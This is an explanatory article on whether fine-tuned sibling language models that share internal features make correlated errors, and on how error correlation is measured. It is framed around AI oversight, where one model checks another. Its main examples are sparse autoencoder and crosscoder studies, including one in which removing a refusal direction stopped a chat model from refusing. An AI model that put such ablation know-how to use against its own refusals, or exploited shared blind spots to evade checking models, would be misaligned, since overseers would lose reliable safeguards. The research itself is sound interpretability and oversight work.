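# Whether shared internal features imply correlated errors across model descendants

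## What do sibling models share, and what is inferred from it?

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. The first, pretraining, trains a network to predict the next word across a very large body of text and produces a base model. The second, fine-tuning, is any further training of that model, such as on conversations, clinical notes or program code. One base model can have many fine-tuned descendants, and two descendants of the same base model are siblings. Siblings start from identical weights, and fine-tuning typically takes far less computation than pretraining, so they tend to remain similar internally. One might infer from this similarity that they also make the same mistakes.

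Whether sibling models make the same errors matters wherever one model checks another. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 percent of questions, and a second, equally accurate model reviews its answers. If the two fail independently, both are wrong on 1 percent of the questions. If they fail on exactly the same questions, both are wrong on 10 percent, and the reviewer never has the right answer when the first model is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a large literature assumes several different models are better than one model used several times. Many papers, for example, have a separate model grade outputs because models tend to favour their own. A sibling is a different model in that its weights differ, but it adds a check only if it also fails on different inputs.

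### Features, circuits and readouts

Suppose a model is asked how many milligrams of a drug to give a 44-pound child when the dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram. The answer is about 200, since 44 pounds is about 20 kilograms. A model that doesn't convert pounds to kilograms would answer 440.

As a model processes this text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes in those activations, often as a direction in the space they span. For example, one feature could be that the weight is in pounds. A circuit is a group of components that carry out a step of the computation, such as turning pounds into kilograms. The readout is the later computation that turns features into an answer. In the simplest case, it is the final layer's weights.

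Now suppose one developer fine-tunes the base model on clinical notes and another fine-tunes it on school arithmetic. Both siblings may still encode "pounds". The clinical model converts the weight and answers 200, while the arithmetic model multiplies the two numbers in the question and answers 440. The definitions allow this, and how often similar cases occur is an empirical question.

### Do features survive fine-tuning?

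Activations mix many features at once, so researchers need a tool to take them apart. The usual one is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. For an activation vector $x$, a common version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The vector $z$ has many more entries than $x$, but the TopK step keeps only the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$. Each entry of $z$ is a latent with its own direction in $W_{dec}$, and the full set of latents is called the dictionary. Researchers treat a latent as a candidate feature when the inputs that activate it have something recognisable in common.

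A simple test of whether features persist through chat tuning is to train an autoencoder on a base model, freeze it, and apply it to the chat version. Researchers who first did this in 2024 found that the transfer usually works, and attributed this to the two models' activations being nearly the same. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each at three depths. Moving from pretraining-style text to chat text raised the share of variance that the autoencoders failed to explain by about 5 percent. Moving from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3 percent. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text, and the autoencoders' learned features carried over well.

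The pattern of which latents activate on a given input carried over much less well. Galichin and colleagues picked out the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which base and chat activations had clearly diverged, which made up 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the base model's dictionary still captured much of what was particular to the chat model, but only a tenth to a half of the latents active in either model on a given token were active in both. They interpret this to mean that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and seldom creates new ones.

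Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a similar split in a much smaller study. Chopra fine-tuned one model separately on four tasks and compared each result with the original. The raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 throughout (1 means that two vectors point the same way), but the similarity of the latents fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer after training on logical inference. That low figure needs careful interpretation because a latent in these autoencoders drops to zero below a threshold, so a small shift in the activations can switch it off entirely. The original model was also already an instruction-tuned descendant, with one billion parameters. Even so, the set of active latents can evidently change considerably while the raw activations stay nearly identical.

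A crosscoder makes the comparison more direct, because researchers train it on two or more models at once. In the version that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe, the models share one set of latent activations $f_j$, but each has its own direction for every latent:

$$\tilde{h}^{base} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{chat} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

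A latent counts as shared if its two directions have similar length, and as specific to the chat model if the length of its base direction is close to zero.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, applied crosscoders to true siblings, which are models trained from the same base model on the same dataset. They trained one sibling by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions, and the other by reinforcement learning, which here rewarded only correct final answers. They did this for both Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. Each sibling shared most latents with its base model. Supervised fine-tuning added a substantial number of latents that were almost exclusive to the new model and dropped some of the base model's, while reinforcement learning did little of either.

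Models that are not siblings can also share a feature dictionary to a surprising extent. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary jointly on four base models from different families, each with about one billion parameters. The shared dictionary kept 96.6 percent of the variance that four dedicated autoencoders explained. Part of this result comes from the training objective, which rewards latents from one model that can reconstruct another model's activations, and Ognev and colleagues claim only that such a dictionary can be learned. Even so, a good shared dictionary clearly does not show that models have a common ancestor.

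### What the tools can miss

A crosscoder has only a few active latents for each input, and training favours those that most reduce the combined reconstruction error of all the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the result as a built-in preference for shared features over exclusive ones. This preference can hide differences that cause errors. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, studied models fine-tuned on narrow material, including some with implanted false facts. The changes inside such models drive the new behaviour, but they are small and rare, so they contribute little to the reconstruction error and a standard crosscoder tends to miss them. A descendant with an implanted false belief makes mistakes that its siblings do not, yet a standard crosscoder could still show it sharing nearly all its features with them.

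The bias can also make shared concepts look exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues showed that an older training objective, which penalises the length of the latents' directions, can push a latent's base-model direction to zero even when the concept is present in the base model. Many latents that looked exclusive to the chat model were artefacts of this penalty. A newer objective, which limits the number of active latents instead, removed most of these artefacts.

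A third problem affects both versions. Minder and colleagues replaced parts of the base model's activations with their chat counterparts and measured how far the next-word predictions moved towards those of the chat model. Over full responses, replacing the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than replacing the part it had reconstructed. The unreconstructed part therefore has a large effect on behaviour, and a high share of explained variance is weak evidence about the models' answers. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates in different places.

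The evidence for persistence is still decent, if "persist" means that a descendant has most of the base model's features available. Persistence in this sense does not imply that siblings activate the same features on the same input.

### The inference, step by step

Written out, the reasoning from shared features to shared mistakes looks like this:

1. Features persist: each sibling still encodes most of the features of the base model.
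2. Features determine answers: what a model answers depends on the features it encodes.
3. So siblings err together: they tend to be wrong on the same inputs.

Each premise is plausible if read loosely. The conclusion needs more than the loose reading, and the missing argument sits in three places.

Models that share features may still differ in which ones they use. Galichin and colleagues studied refusal of harmful requests in Gemma 2 2B, where the chat version refuses and the base version does not. Using a single dictionary for both models, they selected the 64 latents in each that responded most specifically to harmful requests, and only 5 were on both lists. When they combined the chat model's 64 latents into one direction and removed it from that model's activations, the share of harmful prompts that received harmless responses fell from 100% to about 10%, so these latents do contribute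 to refusal. The study compares a descendant with its base model, but if fine-tuning can change which shared features a model uses, two fine-tunings can presumably lead to different selections.

Another is the readout. Two siblings could activate identical features and still weigh them differently on the way to an answer.

The last is whether an error comes from a feature that is present or from one that is missing. Suppose the base model never learned what a certain drug abbreviation stands for. Neither sibling can then encode its meaning unless fine-tuning supplied it, and both will probably fail on questions that depend on it, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer. This is a fairly good argument for shared errors, but it rests on a feature that both siblings lack, and a dictionary of latents has no entry for a feature the model does not encode. The 440-milligram answer is different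 because the "pounds" feature is present but unused, and further training could correct that in one sibling and not the other. Shi and colleagues found something similar. They identified a few latents that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on questions it got right and the base model got wrong. When they forced these latents to a high value in the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, it correctly answered 56 percent of the science questions in their test that it had previously failed. They conclude that the base model already had the knowledge.

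In the same study, the Qwen2.5-7B descendant trained by reinforcement learning scored 76.1 percent on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and its supervised sibling scored 30.1 percent. So the first was right and the second wrong on at least 46 percent of the questions, even though each shared most of its latents with the base model. Shared features are therefore not enough by themselves to imply correlated errors, though this pair is extreme and does not show whether siblings of similar accuracy would make errors on the same questions.

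### Who draws the inference, and how strong is it?

Nobody seems to defend the three steps in exactly this form, but researchers do rely on them. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, write that defects in a foundation model (their term for a base model that others build on) are "likely inherited" by all the models fine-tuned from it. They give this as a reason to measure the effect, which they then try to do. Kim and colleagues, who found that different language models often agree on the same wrong answer, cite work showing that such models have similar internal representations, and suggest that this similarity may explain the agreement. Most of their models are not siblings, so this explanation relies on internal similarity alone, without common ancestry.

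Such passages tend to conflate three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that siblings share some errors, which is almost certainly true but not very informative, because some questions are so ambiguous or hard that models of any ancestry fail on them.

A stronger claim is that siblings share more errors than unrelated models do. This is the claim that matters when choosing a checker, and it depends on what "unrelated" means. A model from another company differs in training data, size and architecture as well as ancestry, so the clean comparison is with a model from a second pretraining run on the same data. The ancestry gap is the error correlation between siblings minus the error correlation between models from the two separate runs. A developer who finds a large gap has reason to look for a checker outside the family, whatever causes the gap.

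The strongest claim is that shared features cause siblings' correlated errors. A large ancestry gap would not establish this, since siblings also inherit much of their readout from the base model and may have had similar fine-tuning. The result of Ognev and colleagues makes the claim even harder to support. If models from different families can also use one dictionary, sharing a dictionary cannot by itself explain why siblings would fail together more often than other models. The explanation would have to be more specific, such as which features become active on which inputs. Testing it would mean altering those features in both siblings and seeing whether their mistakes change together.

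## How is the correlation of two models' errors measured?

Testing these claims requires a measure of how much two models' errors coincide. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes representational similarity, which compares activations on the same inputs, from functional similarity, which compares outputs. Shared features are a kind of representational similarity. Shared errors are a kind of functional similarity, so measuring them requires only the models' answers and an answer key.

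Suppose two sibling models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 four-option questions. Each gets 200 wrong. They miss 100 questions in common, and on 70 of those they choose the same wrong option.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 700 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 100 (70 with the same wrong answer) |

If B reviews A's 200 mistakes, it has the right answer for 100, a different wrong answer for 30 and the same wrong answer for 70. Comparing their answers would therefore flag 130 of the mistakes. If A and B failed independently and picked wrong options at random, they would share about 40 mistakes and give the same wrong answer on about 13 of them, so the comparison would flag about 187.

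### Raw agreement, phi and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, here (700 + 70)/1,000 = 0.77. A variant uses the share on which both are right or both are wrong, here 0.80. Neither measure adjusts for the models' accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate will agree on at least 81 percent of questions, because both are right that often.

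Error correlation removes this effect by comparing joint misses with the number that chance would produce. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the shares of questions that each model gets wrong, and $e_{AB}$ the share that both get wrong. The phi coefficient is

$$\phi = \frac{e_{AB} - e_A e_B}{\sqrt{e_A(1-e_A)\,e_B(1-e_B)}}$$

The phi coefficient, $\phi$, is the Pearson correlation between two models' results on the same questions, with each wrong answer scored 1 and each right answer 0. If each model misses 200 of 1,000 questions and their errors are independent, they should both miss about 40 questions (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If they both miss 100 instead, $\phi$ = (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.375.

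Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a close relative called error consistency, which they used to compare image-recognition networks with people. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, to whether each answer is right or wrong:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = (1-e_A)(1-e_B) + e_A e_B$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{exp}$ is the share expected from independent models. In the example these are 0.80 and 0.68, so $\kappa$ = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375.

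Phi and kappa are equal here because the two models have the same error rate. Both divide the excess, $e_{AB} - e_A e_B$, by an average of $e_A(1-e_B)$ and $e_B(1-e_A)$. Phi uses the geometric mean and kappa uses the arithmetic mean, so kappa is closer to zero whenever the accuracies differ. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, for equally accurate models, kappa can be interpreted as the share of responses that one model copies from the other. If B copied A's result on 37.5 percent of questions and was right or wrong independently of A on the rest, it would share 75 of A's mistakes by copying and another 25 by chance, for a total of 100.

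Neither phi nor kappa depends on which wrong answers the models give. If two models missed exactly the same 200 questions but never chose the same wrong option, both coefficients would still be 1.

### Do the wrong answers match?

Kim and colleagues use same-wrong-answer agreement, which is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In the example it is 70/100 = 0.70, compared with 1/3 if each model picked at random among the three wrong options. It doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. If A and B were both wrong on only 10 questions and gave the same answer on 7 of them, it would still be 0.70.

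Goel and colleagues' measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), takes account of both. It has the same form as kappa but counts agreement on the answer itself, using the probability $q$ that each model gives to each option $o$ of question $x$:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{obs} - c^p_{exp}}{1 - c^p_{exp}}, \qquad c^p_{obs} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_o q_A(x,o)\,q_B(x,o)$$

$$c^p_{exp} = \bar{q}_A\,\bar{q}_B + (1-\bar{q}_A)(1-\bar{q}_B)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{1}{K_x - 1}$$

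Here $\bar{q}$ is the average probability a model gives the correct option, and $K_x$ is the number of options. When researchers have only the chosen answers, they give each choice a probability of 1. In the example, observed agreement is then 0.77 and expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, so CAPA is 0.34. With two options there is only one way to be wrong, so this version of CAPA reduces to error consistency.

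Using probabilities helps when two models are nearly undecided. If one gives two options 0.49 and 0.51 and the other gives them 0.51 and 0.49, they choose different options although their probabilities are nearly the same. But the probabilistic version also depends on confidence. If two identical models give 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of the other three on every question, their observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so their CAPA is 0. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that CAPA stays below 1 for models that are not fully confident, but note that it approaches 1 as confidence rises. This is still a drawback for comparing siblings, because if fine-tuning makes one of them less confident, CAPA can change even though no answer does.

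CAPA also counts questions that both models answer correctly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, exclude these. With one answer per model, their measure is the number of matching wrong answers divided by the number of questions that at least one model misses, which is 70/300 = 0.23 in the example. They then correct it for chance:

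$$\kappa_W = \frac{W - W_{exp}}{1 - W_{exp}}, \qquad W_{exp} = \frac{e_A e_B}{e_A + e_B - e_A e_B}\,h$$

The fraction in $W_{exp}$ is the chance that both models are wrong given that at least one is. The factor $h$ is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. Tieman and Markou estimate it from the other models in their study. If nearly every model tends to choose the same wrong option, $h$ is high and a match between A and B counts for less. With $h$ = 1/3 the example gives 0.20, and with $h$ = 0.60 it gives 0.18. In their own work, they sample five answers per question from each model and compare each answer from one model with each answer from the other, for up to 25 pairings. They note that the result still mixes how often two models fail together with how often they choose the same wrong answer.

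Changing the example shows what each measure responds to. The last column uses $h$ = 1/3.

| Case | Raw agreement (same answer) | Phi | Kappa | Same wrong answer | CAPA (chosen answers) | Tieman and Markou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Only 33 of the 100 shared misses match | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Shared misses fall to 40, of which 28 match | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
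| B misses only 50, all of which A also misses, and 35 match | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The phi coefficient is the most direct measure of whether sibling models fail on the same inputs. Same-wrong-answer agreement is a useful second measure because it shows how many shared failures a developer would miss by comparing the models' answers.

### How accuracy and answer options distort comparisons

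In the bottom row of the table, B is wrong only where A is also wrong, so A can never correct B. Yet phi is only 0.46 and kappa only 0.35, the highest values possible when one model misses 20 percent of questions and the other 5 percent. Klein and colleagues therefore consider kappa straightforward to interpret only when the two models' accuracies are well matched. If one model makes no mistakes, kappa is 0 however many the other makes.

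This limit affects the Qwen siblings that Shi and colleagues trained, which scored 76.1 and 30.1 percent on CommonsenseQA. With accuracies so far apart, their kappa could not exceed 0.24 even if the worse model missed every question the better one missed. A low kappa for that pair would give little evidence of whether they share weaknesses.

The limit does not explain every low value, however. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors when judging which of two responses is better. On one dataset, six frontier models averaged 89 percent accuracy and five smaller open-weight models averaged 66 percent. The average correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight model was 0.07. Two models with exactly those average accuracies could reach about 0.49, so most of the gap between 0.07 and 0.49 must have another cause.

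Highly accurate models leave few errors to compare. Three frontier judges from different companies in the same study were 91 to 93 percent accurate, with an average error correlation of 0.56. Each made about 30 mistakes on 400 items, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation ran from 0.42 to 0.68. Klein and colleagues recommend computing such intervals by resampling the questions many times, but warn that the resampled kappas also tend to be too low when there are few trials and accuracy is near 0 or 100 percent. For A and B, a standard large-sample approximation gives an interval of about 0.30 to 0.45. With 1,000 questions, a difference of 0.05 between a pair of siblings and a pair of unrelated models could therefore easily be noise.

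The number of answer options matters most for same-wrong-answer agreement. Kim and colleagues found average agreement of 0.60 on a leaderboard with four options per question and 0.42 on another where most questions had ten. Random choice among the wrong options would give 0.33 on the first and 0.127 on the second, so agreement was 1.8 times the chance level on the first and 3.3 times on the second. As a share of the possible excess over chance, however, agreement was higher on the first leaderboard, at 0.40 against 0.34. The ranking therefore depends on the correction, and both corrections assume that wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true.

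Phi also depends on the number of answer options, because models sometimes guess correctly. Suppose two models don't know the answers to the same 200 of 1,000 questions, guess independently on those and get the rest right. The expected phi is about 0.44 with two options, 0.71 with four and 0.88 with ten, even though the questions they can't answer are the same each time. This makes it hard to compare ancestry gaps between tests with different numbers of options.

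### Why average scores are not enough

Published results often give only average scores, by subject or by benchmark. Correlating these averages does not show whether two models make the same mistakes, because the models can have the same strong and weak subjects but get different questions wrong.

Suppose 500 of the 1,000 questions are on history and 500 on law, and A and B each miss 50 history questions and 150 law questions. If they fail independently within each subject, they share about 5 mistakes in history and 45 in law, and phi is only 0.06. With the same subject scores, they could also share no mistakes, which would make phi −0.25, or all 200, which would make it 1.

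Geirhos and colleagues make the same criticism of other measures that pool over individual trials, such as comparisons of how often each model confuses one category with another. Two models might mistake cats for dogs equally often but on different photographs. Determining whether their failures coincide requires their answers to individual questions. Even with those answers, a positive phi may partly reflect item difficulty, since some questions are hard for models of any ancestry.

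### Correcting for sampling noise

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same model can be right on one run and wrong on the next. This randomness lowers the measured correlation. Suppose A and B each fail half the time on the same 400 questions and never fail on the other 600. Their weaknesses are identical, but on a single run each will miss about 200 questions and both will miss about 100, which gives a phi of 0.375, as in the original example. Two runs of A alone would have the same correlation.

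The correlation between repeated runs of one model is its reliability. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two reliabilities and the noise in the two models is independent, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$. Spearman's correction reverses this:

$$r_{true} = \frac{r_{obs}}{\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}}$$

An observed correlation of 0.80 becomes 0.80/0.90 = 0.89 when both reliabilities are 0.90. When the models' weaknesses are identical, the corrected correlation is 0.375/0.375 = 1, as it should be. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) uses the formula in the ordinary way, to correct correlations between models' ratings and survey averages for noise in both.

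A model's ratings of the same item can vary considerably between runs. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times, and the correlation between repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 depending on the model and prompt. At the low end, a model and its exact copy would show an error correlation of about 0.50.

Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting a model's runs into two halves and correlating the results across questions. Each half has half the data, so the reliability of the full set is $2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the halves. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this to a study of how irrelevant context changes models' answers, with 20 runs per question with the context and 20 without. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, reliability was at least 0.75 for all eight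 models. At worst, noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.30 to about 0.22. The observed correlations between models were close to zero, which noise alone could not explain.

The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low, because it divides by a small and uncertain number. It can even produce correlations above 1. *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends first checking that both reliabilities are clearly above zero, then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which keeps the correction modest. If either reliability fails this check, the paper advises reporting that no correction is possible.

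The uncorrected correlation is the right one for a developer who will take one answer from each sibling, because it describes how often both answers will be wrong. The corrected correlation is the right one for someone who wants to know whether siblings have the same weaknesses. If the siblings answer more consistently than the models they are compared with, that alone will make the uncorrected ancestry gap look larger.

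### How many independent models is a group worth?

With more than two models, the correlation can be converted into an effective number of models. Suppose $n$ models have the same error rate and every pair has the same error correlation $r$. The share of them that is wrong varies from question to question, and its variance is $1 + (n-1)r$ times what it would be for independent models. Dividing $n$ by this factor gives

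$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Ten siblings at $r$ = 0.375 count as 10/4.375, or about 2.3 independent models. Adding more siblings helps little, because the count can never exceed $1/r$, or about 2.7.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average phi was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, ten repeated ratings from a single model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. If ten sibling models had an effective number in that range, they would provide little more information than asking one model ten times.

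Hossain and colleagues count their main group of ten judges as about 3.5 independent judges. They caution that this number, which describes the variance of the group's average error, does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote or mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

The assumption of equal correlations also matters. Suppose a set of ten models contains six identical copies of one model and four others that are independent of it and of each other. The average correlation over the 45 pairs is 1/3, so the formula gives an effective number of 2.5 independent models. That is correct for a plain average of all ten, in which the copies dominate. But a developer who kept only one copy and the four others would have five independent models.

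Kohli checks for such cases with a second estimate, $n/\lambda_{max}$, where $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of pairwise correlations. When all the correlations are equal, the two estimates agree. For the six copies and four others, the second estimate is 10/6, or about 1.7, and its difference from the first estimate of 2.5 reveals the cluster. For Kohli's judges, the two estimates were 2.18 and 2.16, although the pairwise correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

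Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. Sibling models within a larger, more varied group could be such a subgroup, so studies need to report the correlations among siblings separately from the average.

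## Can siblings share features and make different mistakes?

Suppose three sibling models answer yes or no to whether one sentence contradicts another. All three encode the same two features. One, a shortcut, is whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never". Such words are common in contradictions, but the shortcut gives the wrong answer on 10 percent of inputs. The other feature, the real cue, is whether the two meanings conflict. The models misencode it on 5 percent of inputs, independently of when the shortcut fails. Model A bases its answers on the shortcut, while models B and C use the real cue.

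On 1,000 questions, the expected results are:

| Shortcut | Real cue | Questions | A | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 855 | right | right |
| wrong | right | 95 | wrong | right |
| right | wrong | 45 | right | wrong |
| wrong | wrong | 5 | wrong | wrong |

Models A, B and C share all their features. A misses 100 questions and B misses 50, and they have only 5 misses in common, which is what chance would produce, so their error correlation (phi) is 0. B and C miss the same 50 questions, so their error correlation is 1. B would therefore have the right answer for 95 of A's 100 mistakes if it reviewed them, while C would have the right answer for none of B's.

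The phi of 0 for A and B depends on the assumption that the two features fail independently. Each model repeats one feature, so the correlation between the models' errors is the correlation between the features' errors. Phi would be 0.69 if the real cue failed only on inputs where the shortcut also failed, and −0.08 if the two never failed together.

Siblings can have unrelated errors even when they are equally accurate and answer as well as their shared features allow. Suppose instead that each feature fails on 10 percent of questions, and that "yes" and "no" are equally common. A and B are then both 90 percent accurate, and phi is still 0. No other way of combining the two features would do better, because they disagree on 18 percent of questions and each is right on half of those.

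### How far can readouts differ?

More generally, let $h$ be the activation vector that two siblings both produce for an input, and let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be their readouts, with one row for each possible answer. The siblings answer

$$\hat{y}_1 = \arg\max_k\,(W_1 h)_k, \qquad \hat{y}_2 = \arg\max_k\,(W_2 h)_k$$

The two models disagree whenever their highest-scoring answers differ. With only two answers, each readout reduces to a single vector $w$, its "yes" row minus its "no" row, and the model answers "yes" when $w \cdot h$ is positive. In the example, we can write $h = (s, c)$, where $s$ is the shortcut, $c$ is the real cue, and each is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Model A could have $w = (1, 0)$ and model B could have $w = (0, 1)$.

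Much less extreme readouts give the same result. When the features disagree, a model with $w = (1.1, 0.9)$ follows the shortcut, and a model with $w = (0.9, 1.1)$ follows the real cue. These two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but their errors are uncorrelated. This matters for siblings because they inherit the base model's readout and may change it only slightly. The example is sensitive to small changes in the readout, though, because the two features are almost evenly balanced. If activations were spread evenly in all directions, two readouts this similar would disagree on about 6 percent of inputs, compared with 14 percent in the example.

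In a deep network, the readout also includes every layer after the one being compared. In their 2023 survey, Klabunde and colleagues note that when two models' outputs differ, their activations must also differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Two siblings can match closely halfway through the network and diverge after that, so a claim that they share features needs to specify the layer.

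### What a hidden layer reveals about a network's answers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out this relationship exactly for a simple class of networks. A two-layer linear network computes hidden activations $h = Vx$ from an input $x$, and then outputs $\hat{y} = Wh$. Its function is the product $WV$, and many pairs of weights have the same product. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

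$$(W Q^{-1})(Q V) = W V$$

Replacing $V$ with $QV$ can stretch or shear the hidden activations, and replacing $W$ with $WQ^{-1}$ undoes the change before it reaches the output, so different representations can produce the same function. Changing $W$ while keeping $V$ fixed can also produce a different function from the same representation.

Braun and colleagues describe every pair of weights that solves a given task with the lowest possible training error, and find that the hidden activations can be almost arbitrary. In one demonstration, the network links items to their positions in a hierarchy, and they chose weights that arrange the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. The outputs are still correct, even though the activations don't reflect the hierarchy.

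The same study also tested a common way of comparing networks, using linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's. Pairs of networks that computed the same function scored only slightly higher on average than pairs that computed different functions. The score depended more on the kind of solution each network had found. For example, a network whose hidden layer also carried information irrelevant to the task could predict many other networks' activations well, whatever those networks computed.

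Training data do not cover some directions of the input space, and a network's weights along those directions can take any value without affecting the training error. Braun and colleagues conclude that hidden activations on the training inputs give no information about performance on a second dataset. Two networks that differ in these weights could have the same hidden activations on every training input and fail on different new inputs.

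### Why noise in the weights matters

Separately trained networks often develop similar hidden activations, which is puzzling if those activations can be almost anything. Braun and colleagues looked for a practical advantage that would favour some representations over others. They found one in robustness to noise in the weights, but not in robustness to noise in the inputs.

A network with a single hidden unit shows why. Suppose it should output its input $x$ unchanged. Its input and readout weights could both be 1, or they could be 10 and 0.1. An error of $\xi$ in the input causes an error of $\xi$ in the output of both versions, because the product of the weights is the same. But a small error $\delta$ in the readout weight causes an output error of $\delta x$ in the first version and $10\,\delta x$ in the second, whose hidden activation is ten times larger. The same error in the input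 weight causes an output error of $\delta x$ in the first version and only $0.1\,\delta x$ in the second. With independent errors in both weights, the expected squared error is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2 in the first version and 100 + 0.01 = 100.01 in the second.

For larger networks, the expected losses are

$$L_{input} = \tfrac{\sigma_x^2}{2}\,\lVert WV \rVert^2 + \text{const}, \qquad L_{weights} \propto \lVert VX \rVert^2 + \lVert W \rVert^2 + \text{const}$$

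where $X$ contains the training inputs, $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the input noise, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The weight-noise formula assumes a convenient scaling of the noise in the two layers. Input noise depends only on the product $WV$, so it leaves the division of work between the layers open. Weight noise depends on the hidden activations $VX$ and the readout $W$ separately. Minimising it fixes the hidden activations up to rotation and reflection, so the training data alone determine which inputs have similar activations. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific.

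Even a task-specific representation does not determine the network's answers. In the formula for the most robust solutions, negating every target leaves the similarities between inputs unchanged. A network trained to give the opposite answer to every yes-or-no question could therefore have exactly the same internal similarities. Robustness to weight noise can explain why networks trained on the same task end up alike, but siblings are already alike because they start from the same weights.

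Braun and colleagues checked these ideas in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They rearranged the activations of 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. They also rewrote the trained networks in ways that exactly preserved the outputs, such as rescaling units or adding units with no effect. Most of these rewritten networks lost accuracy faster than the originals as weight noise increased. The proofs cover only linear networks, and the study doesn't involve language models or fine-tuning.

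### Last-layer retraining

Work on image classifiers had already produced pairs of networks with identical features and different readouts. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies networks that rely on shortcuts. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of the birds have the expected background, waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. A network trained on these images does well on average but often fails when the background doesn't match the bird.

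Kirichenko and colleagues first tested whether such networks had learned anything about the birds themselves. They trained one network on images in which the background always matched the bird. On ordinary test images, its accuracy was 38.4 percent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy was 94 percent on the worse of the two bird types, almost the same as for a network trained only on birds without backgrounds. The network encoded the birds well but relied on the background when there was one.

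They then took networks trained on the standard 95 percent version, froze all but the last layer, and fitted a new one on a small set in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 percent.

The original and retrained networks have exactly the same features, as models A and B do, so any difference in their errors comes from the readout alone. In the original network's worst group, the retrained network corrected at least 72 percent of the errors. Its average accuracy was lower, so it must also have made new errors, on at least 4 percent of images by the same weighting. Kirichenko and colleagues did not report error correlations, but the two networks clearly fail on many different images.

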